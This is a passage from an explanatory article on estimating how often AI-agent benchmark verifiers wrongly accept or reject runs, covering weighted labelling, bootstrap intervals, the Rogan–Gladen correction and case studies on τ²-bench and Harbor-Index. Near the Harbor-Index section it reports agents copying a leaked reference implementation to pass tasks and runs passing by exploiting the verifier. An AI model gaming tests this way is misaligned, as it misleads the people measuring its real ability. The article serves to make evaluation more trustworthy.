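Suppose the builder runs the strong model five times on each of the 100 refund tasks. The verifier accepts 288 of the 500 runs and rejects 212. People label 60 randomly chosen runs from each group and find that 10 of the 60 accepted runs failed and 17 of the 60 rejected runs succeeded.

| Verdict | Runs | Labelled | Labelled runs that succeeded | Estimated successes in all runs |
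|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Accepted** | 288 | 60 | 50 | 240 |
| **Rejected** | 212 | 60 | 17 | 60 |
| **Total** | 500 | 120 | 67 | 300 |

The model therefore succeeded in about 300 of 500 runs, or 60%, compared with its score of 57.6%. Dividing 67 by 120 would give 56%, which is wrong because the accepted and rejected groups differ in size. Each labelled run stands for 4.8 runs if it was accepted and about 3.5 if it was rejected.

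The verifier rejected about 60 of the 300 successful runs, a false rejection rate of 20%. It accepted about 48 of the 200 failed runs, a false acceptance rate of 24%.

To see how precise the 60% is, let *w* be a group's share of all runs and *p* the share of its labelled runs that succeeded. With 60 labels in each group, the standard error is

√(*w*₁²*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/60 + *w*₂²*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/60).

Here *w*₁ is 0.576, *p*₁ is 50/60, *w*₂ is 0.424 and *p*₂ is 17/60. The standard error is 0.037, and multiplying it by 1.96 gives a margin of about 7 points, so the 95% interval is 53% to 67%. A similar calculation gives intervals of about 13% to 27% for the false rejection rate and about 13% to 35% for the false acceptance rate.

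These labels show that the verifier makes many mistakes in both directions, which the builder could not have learned from the score. The score of 57.6% may still be right, since it lies well inside the interval for true success.

The 7 points cover only the uncertainty from labelling 120 runs instead of all 500. A claim about how the model would do on other refund tasks also has to allow for the choice of tasks. Five runs of one task are not five independent observations, because the model often makes the same mistake in all of them, and so does the verifier. If *n* runs include *m* runs of each task, and the results of two runs of the same task have a correlation of *r*, they are worth about

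*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*r*)

independent runs. With a correlation of 0.5, the 500 runs are worth about 167. Even with perfect labels, the interval would then be about 7 points either way, compared with 4 for 500 independent runs.

A cluster bootstrap accounts for both sources of uncertainty. A program draws 100 tasks at random with replacement from the original 100, so some appear more than once and others not at all. It then recalculates the estimate from all the runs and labels of each drawn task. The program repeats this 10,000 times, and the interval spans the middle 95% of the resulting estimates.

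### Repairing the verifier and measuring again

The builder can use the 27 wrong verdicts to find what to fix, and can turn each of these runs into a new test script. The labels describe the runs, so they remain valid after the verifier is repaired. The repaired verifier can therefore score all 500 stored runs without another model call.

But the builder designed the repair around these 120 labelled runs, so the new verifier will probably do better on them than on others. A fair test needs labels for some of the remaining 380 runs. If people check 60 newly accepted runs and find no failures, up to 5% of accepted runs could still be wrong by the 3/*n* rule. The builder also has to run all the scripts again.

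A new model requires new runs and new labels. So does a change to the harness, such as a longer time limit or a different tool, because it can change how agents succeed and fail. Training a model against the verifier requires labeling runs throughout training, because the verifier's error rates can change as the model learns.

A model or website can change without the builder's knowledge. Kapoor and colleagues report that the hosting company Together AI replaced the DeepSeek R1 model with a newer version under the same name. Evaluations from before and after the switch appear to test the same model but can't be compared. In OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks, Zhu and colleagues found that website changes had broken 13 of 46 browser tasks, which lowered one agent's score on them by 28 points. Labelling a few new runs before each round of testing helps catch such changes.

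### The Rogan–Gladen correction

Once the builder knows the error rates for a model, they can correct its later scores without labelling every new batch. The previous section gave the expected score *S* as a function of the true success rate *s*, the false rejection rate (FRR) and the false acceptance rate (FAR). Solving that formula for *s* gives

*s* = (*S* − FAR) / (1 − FRR − FAR).

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a condition is from an imperfect test. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for model judges.

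For the 500 refund runs, the formula gives (0.576 − 0.24) / 0.56 = 0.60, the same as the direct estimate. The formula becomes useful when the same model attempts new refund tasks of the same kind. If the model scores 52% on 400 such tasks, its true success rate is about (0.52 − 0.24) / 0.56, or 50%.

The correction still works when the new tasks are harder or easier than the old ones, as long as the verifier's error rates on successes and on failures stay the same. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) tested this by changing the share of successes among the labelled examples. The correction stayed within 0.7 points of the truth on average. The paper's own method, which calibrates a judge's numerical scores, was off by 14 points when successes made up 30% or 70% of the examples instead of about half. Without such a mismatch, however, its intervals were nine times narrower than the correction's.

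It's a mistake to correct one model's score with error rates measured on another. Model B in the previous section actually succeeded on 57% of tasks and scored 58.9%. Correcting its score with model A's rates of 20% and 24% gives about 62%, which is further from 57% than the uncorrected score. Rates from scripts are no better, because if the verifier makes no errors on the scripts, both rates are zero and the formula returns the raw score.

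*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) therefore states that reusing the rates across models depends on an assumption it calls judge invariance. It may hold for some pairs of models, but checking this requires labels from both. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) had to make a similar assumption about its judge, which compared points from different reviews of scientific papers. The labelled examples all involved AI reviews, but the researchers also applied the resulting rates to pairs of human reviews. They fairly describe this assumption as "plausible but untested".

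The correction also magnifies errors in the score. Dividing by 0.56 makes them about 1.8 times as large, and the factor would be ten if the two error rates added up to 90%. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) corrected a difference between two conditions using 48 labelled examples for each. The difference fell from 11.3 points to 3.2, and its interval included zero, so the paper concludes that the correction can't support a main result. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, one of the two rates for a film catalogue was estimated from only three labels, and three of the four corrected results were below zero.

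### Four kinds of evaluator on τ²-bench

*When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Sungbin Im) applies most of this procedure to τ²-bench. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini each attempted 50 airline tasks and 40 retail tasks, three times in each of four setups, for a total of 2,160 runs. One setup had no gates, and the other three had different gates, which are checks made before the agent can change the database.

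Im compared four ways of scoring the runs. The first, native scoring, uses the benchmark's own verifier, which compares the final database and the agent's actions with the answer key. The second is a model judge that reads the conversation and tool calls, and the third is the same judge with the deployment policy added. The fourth, a commit-boundary check, is a short program that checks only whether the agent changed the database when the task called for a change.

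Native scoring failed 1,007 runs, and the basic judge passed 929 of them. To find out which evaluator was right, Im and a colleague labelled 120 runs without seeing the model's name, the answer key or any verdict. The sample was chosen to cover different patterns of disagreement, so Im weighted the runs to make the sample represent the full set.

The study reports wrong verdicts as shares of all runs. Dividing them by the estimated share of failed runs (43.2%) or successful runs (56.8%) gives the approximate error rates in this table. These rates are based on the labels for whether the agent handled the request correctly, and the judges read the full conversations.

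| Evaluator | Agreement with people | False acceptance rate | False rejection rate | Forbidden changes passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Native scoring** | 82% | 16% | 20% | 0 of 11 |
| **Commit-boundary check** | 77% | 50% | 3% | 0 of 11 |
| **GPT-4.1 mini as judge** | 60% | 89% | 2% | 10 of 11 |
| **GPT-4.1 mini with the policy** | 62% | 89% | 0% | 11 of 11 |
| **GPT-5.6 Sol as judge** | 74% | 30% | 23% | 6 of 11 |
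| **GPT-5.6 Sol with the policy** | 58% | 0% | 74% | 0 of 11 |

Native scoring agreed with the human labels most often. It passed some failed runs and failed some successful ones, but as in the refund example, these errors nearly cancelled out. It passed 53.4% of the runs, compared with 56.8% labelled successful.

As a judge, GPT-4.1 mini accepted almost every run, with or without the deployment policy. It passed one run in which the agent cancelled a reservation against the rules and the conversation ended politely. GPT-5.6 Sol was much better without the policy, but with it failed 40 of the 55 fully correct runs. Giving a judge more information can therefore change the direction of its errors without making it more accurate.

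Asking a judge twice would not have revealed any of this, because GPT-4.1 mini usually repeated its errors. In the main experiment, it gave the same verdict both times in 98.2% of runs.

The commit-boundary check caught all 11 forbidden changes because the study defines a forbidden change as exactly what the check detects, a change to the database in a task that required none. The check missed 29 of the 53 runs in which the labellers found a wrong decision about changing the database. In 25 of those 29, the agent was supposed to make a change but got the content or timing wrong. At the refund desk, the check would accept a refund of the wrong amount.

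These rates are rough because they come from 120 labels, and the second labeller worked at the same company as Im. They also apply only to agents based on GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini. Native scoring could be more or less accurate on a newer agent's runs.

### Why selecting hard tasks also selects broken ones

Builders also use model runs to choose tasks, often keeping the ones that the best models fail. This makes a benchmark harder, but it also raises the share of tasks that no agent can pass because the verifier or environment is faulty.

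Suppose 50 of 1,000 tasks (5%) are broken in this way, and 20% of the 950 sound tasks are hard enough to survive the filter. The survivors are 190 sound tasks and all 50 broken ones, so about 21% are broken. In general, if a share *b* of the tasks is broken and a share *f* of the sound tasks survives, the broken share of the survivors is

*b* / (*b* + (1 − *b*)*f*).

As models improve, fewer sound tasks survive. If only 5% of them did, about 51% of the survivors would be broken.

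Terminal-Bench's *Harbor-Index* started with 6,627 tasks from 54 benchmarks. Three strong models attempted each task three times with each of two scaffolds, and the task was kept if at most 6 of the 18 runs succeeded. That left 1,311 tasks, about 20%.

A language model then examined each task's instruction, tests, reference solution and runs, and reduced the set to 307. Fourteen human reviewers checked these, and a panel of three chose 100. Even after the automated audit, the reviewers rejected roughly a third of the hardest candidates as broken. In one Gaia2 task, the environment never triggered the events the agent had to wait for, so every run timed out.

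The builders ran models on the remaining 100 tasks repeatedly. A model judge labelled each pass or failure as true or false and cited the evidence. Reviewers repaired the faulty tasks, and the models tried them again. This process revealed that in tasks from FeatureBench, a programming benchmark, the agent's container held a copy of the reference implementation, which the stronger models had been copying to pass. A null agent or reference solution would not have revealed the leak, since neither looks for files to copy. The builders dropped the tasks they couldn't repair, which left 82 in the final set.

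A judge then examined 1,414 runs on the finished benchmark and found that 9 had passed by exploiting the verifier and 39 had failed because of faults in the verifier or infrastructure. Terminal-Bench concludes that about 97% of the verdicts are correct.

That figure combines two very different error rates. The judge counted 1,232 honest failures, which leaves 134 honest successes. The false acceptance rate is therefore 9 of 1,241, or 0.7%. If all 39 wrongly failed runs had really succeeded, the false rejection rate would be 39 of 173, or about 23%. The true rate may be lower, because an infrastructure fault may have stopped some of these agents before they finished. When most runs in a benchmark fail, a verifier can be right 97% of the time and still reject a large share of the successes.

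### Is the labelling worth its cost?

Labelling takes skilled people away from other work. Six reviewers labelled 200 runs for *Harbor-Index* in two passes. Each pass took about 10 minutes per run, for a total of about 66 hours. At that speed, two people could each label all 120 refund runs in 20 hours.

The reviewers also had the harder job of sorting failures into 18 kinds, and they disagreed so often that the builders eventually abandoned the scheme. Deciding whether a customer got the right refund should be quicker. Long programming tasks may take longer to judge, and about 30% of the tasks in *Harbor-Index* need expertise outside computer science just to understand the instruction.

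A builder with less time can label 30 runs from each group. The interval for true success widens from about 7 points to 10, but this sample will usually still reveal a serious fault. If 10% of accepted runs are wrong, the chance that 30 random ones include at least one error is 96%. To check that the first person's labels are reliable, a second person needs to label only part of the sample. Both shortcuts are better than having a model do all the labelling, because nobody would then know how often the model was wrong.

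### Can models test a verifier that exists to test models?

The builder needs the verifier to find out how good the models are, but can still use their runs to test the verifier, because people decide which runs succeeded. Even a poor model's runs are useful, since its failures are also evidence of what the verifier accepts.

The objection is stronger when a model labels the runs, because that model may make the same mistakes as the verifier. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* therefore checks its judge against human labels and reports the remaining errors. Agreement between two models is weaker evidence than agreement with human labels. For *Harbor-Index*, a second model agreed with the first on 89% of 74 task audits, but both could have overlooked the same faults.

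Human labels don't fully answer the objection. A builder can test the verifier only on models that exist, and a later model may fail in a new way, so each new model needs its own sample of runs.

### What a builder may claim from scripts alone

Some builders will publish a benchmark before they have labelled any model runs. They can still report which scripts they ran, how many times, and what the verifier decided. For the refund desk, an honest statement would be:

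"The verifier accepted the reference solution in all ten runs of each of the 100 tasks, rejected the null agent on every task, and correctly classified all 600 altered solutions. We have not measured its error rates on runs by language models."

The builder should also report the scores of the policy-blind scripts, such as 60% for approving every refund, so that readers can compare them with a model's score. A verifier that judges 99% of the scripts correctly shouldn't be called "99% accurate", because that percentage depends on which scripts the builder wrote. The exception is a task so small that the builder can list every possible outcome and check the verdict on each. The script results also don't show that the benchmark ranks models in the right order.

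After labelling the 500 runs, the builder can publish the estimated error rates with their intervals, the name and version of the model, and the date. Zhu and colleagues also ask builders to describe the flaws they could not remove and estimate their effect on the scores. A reader who sees that the verifier wrongly accepts 13% to 35% of one model's failures will know that a two-point lead is weak evidence of a better model.
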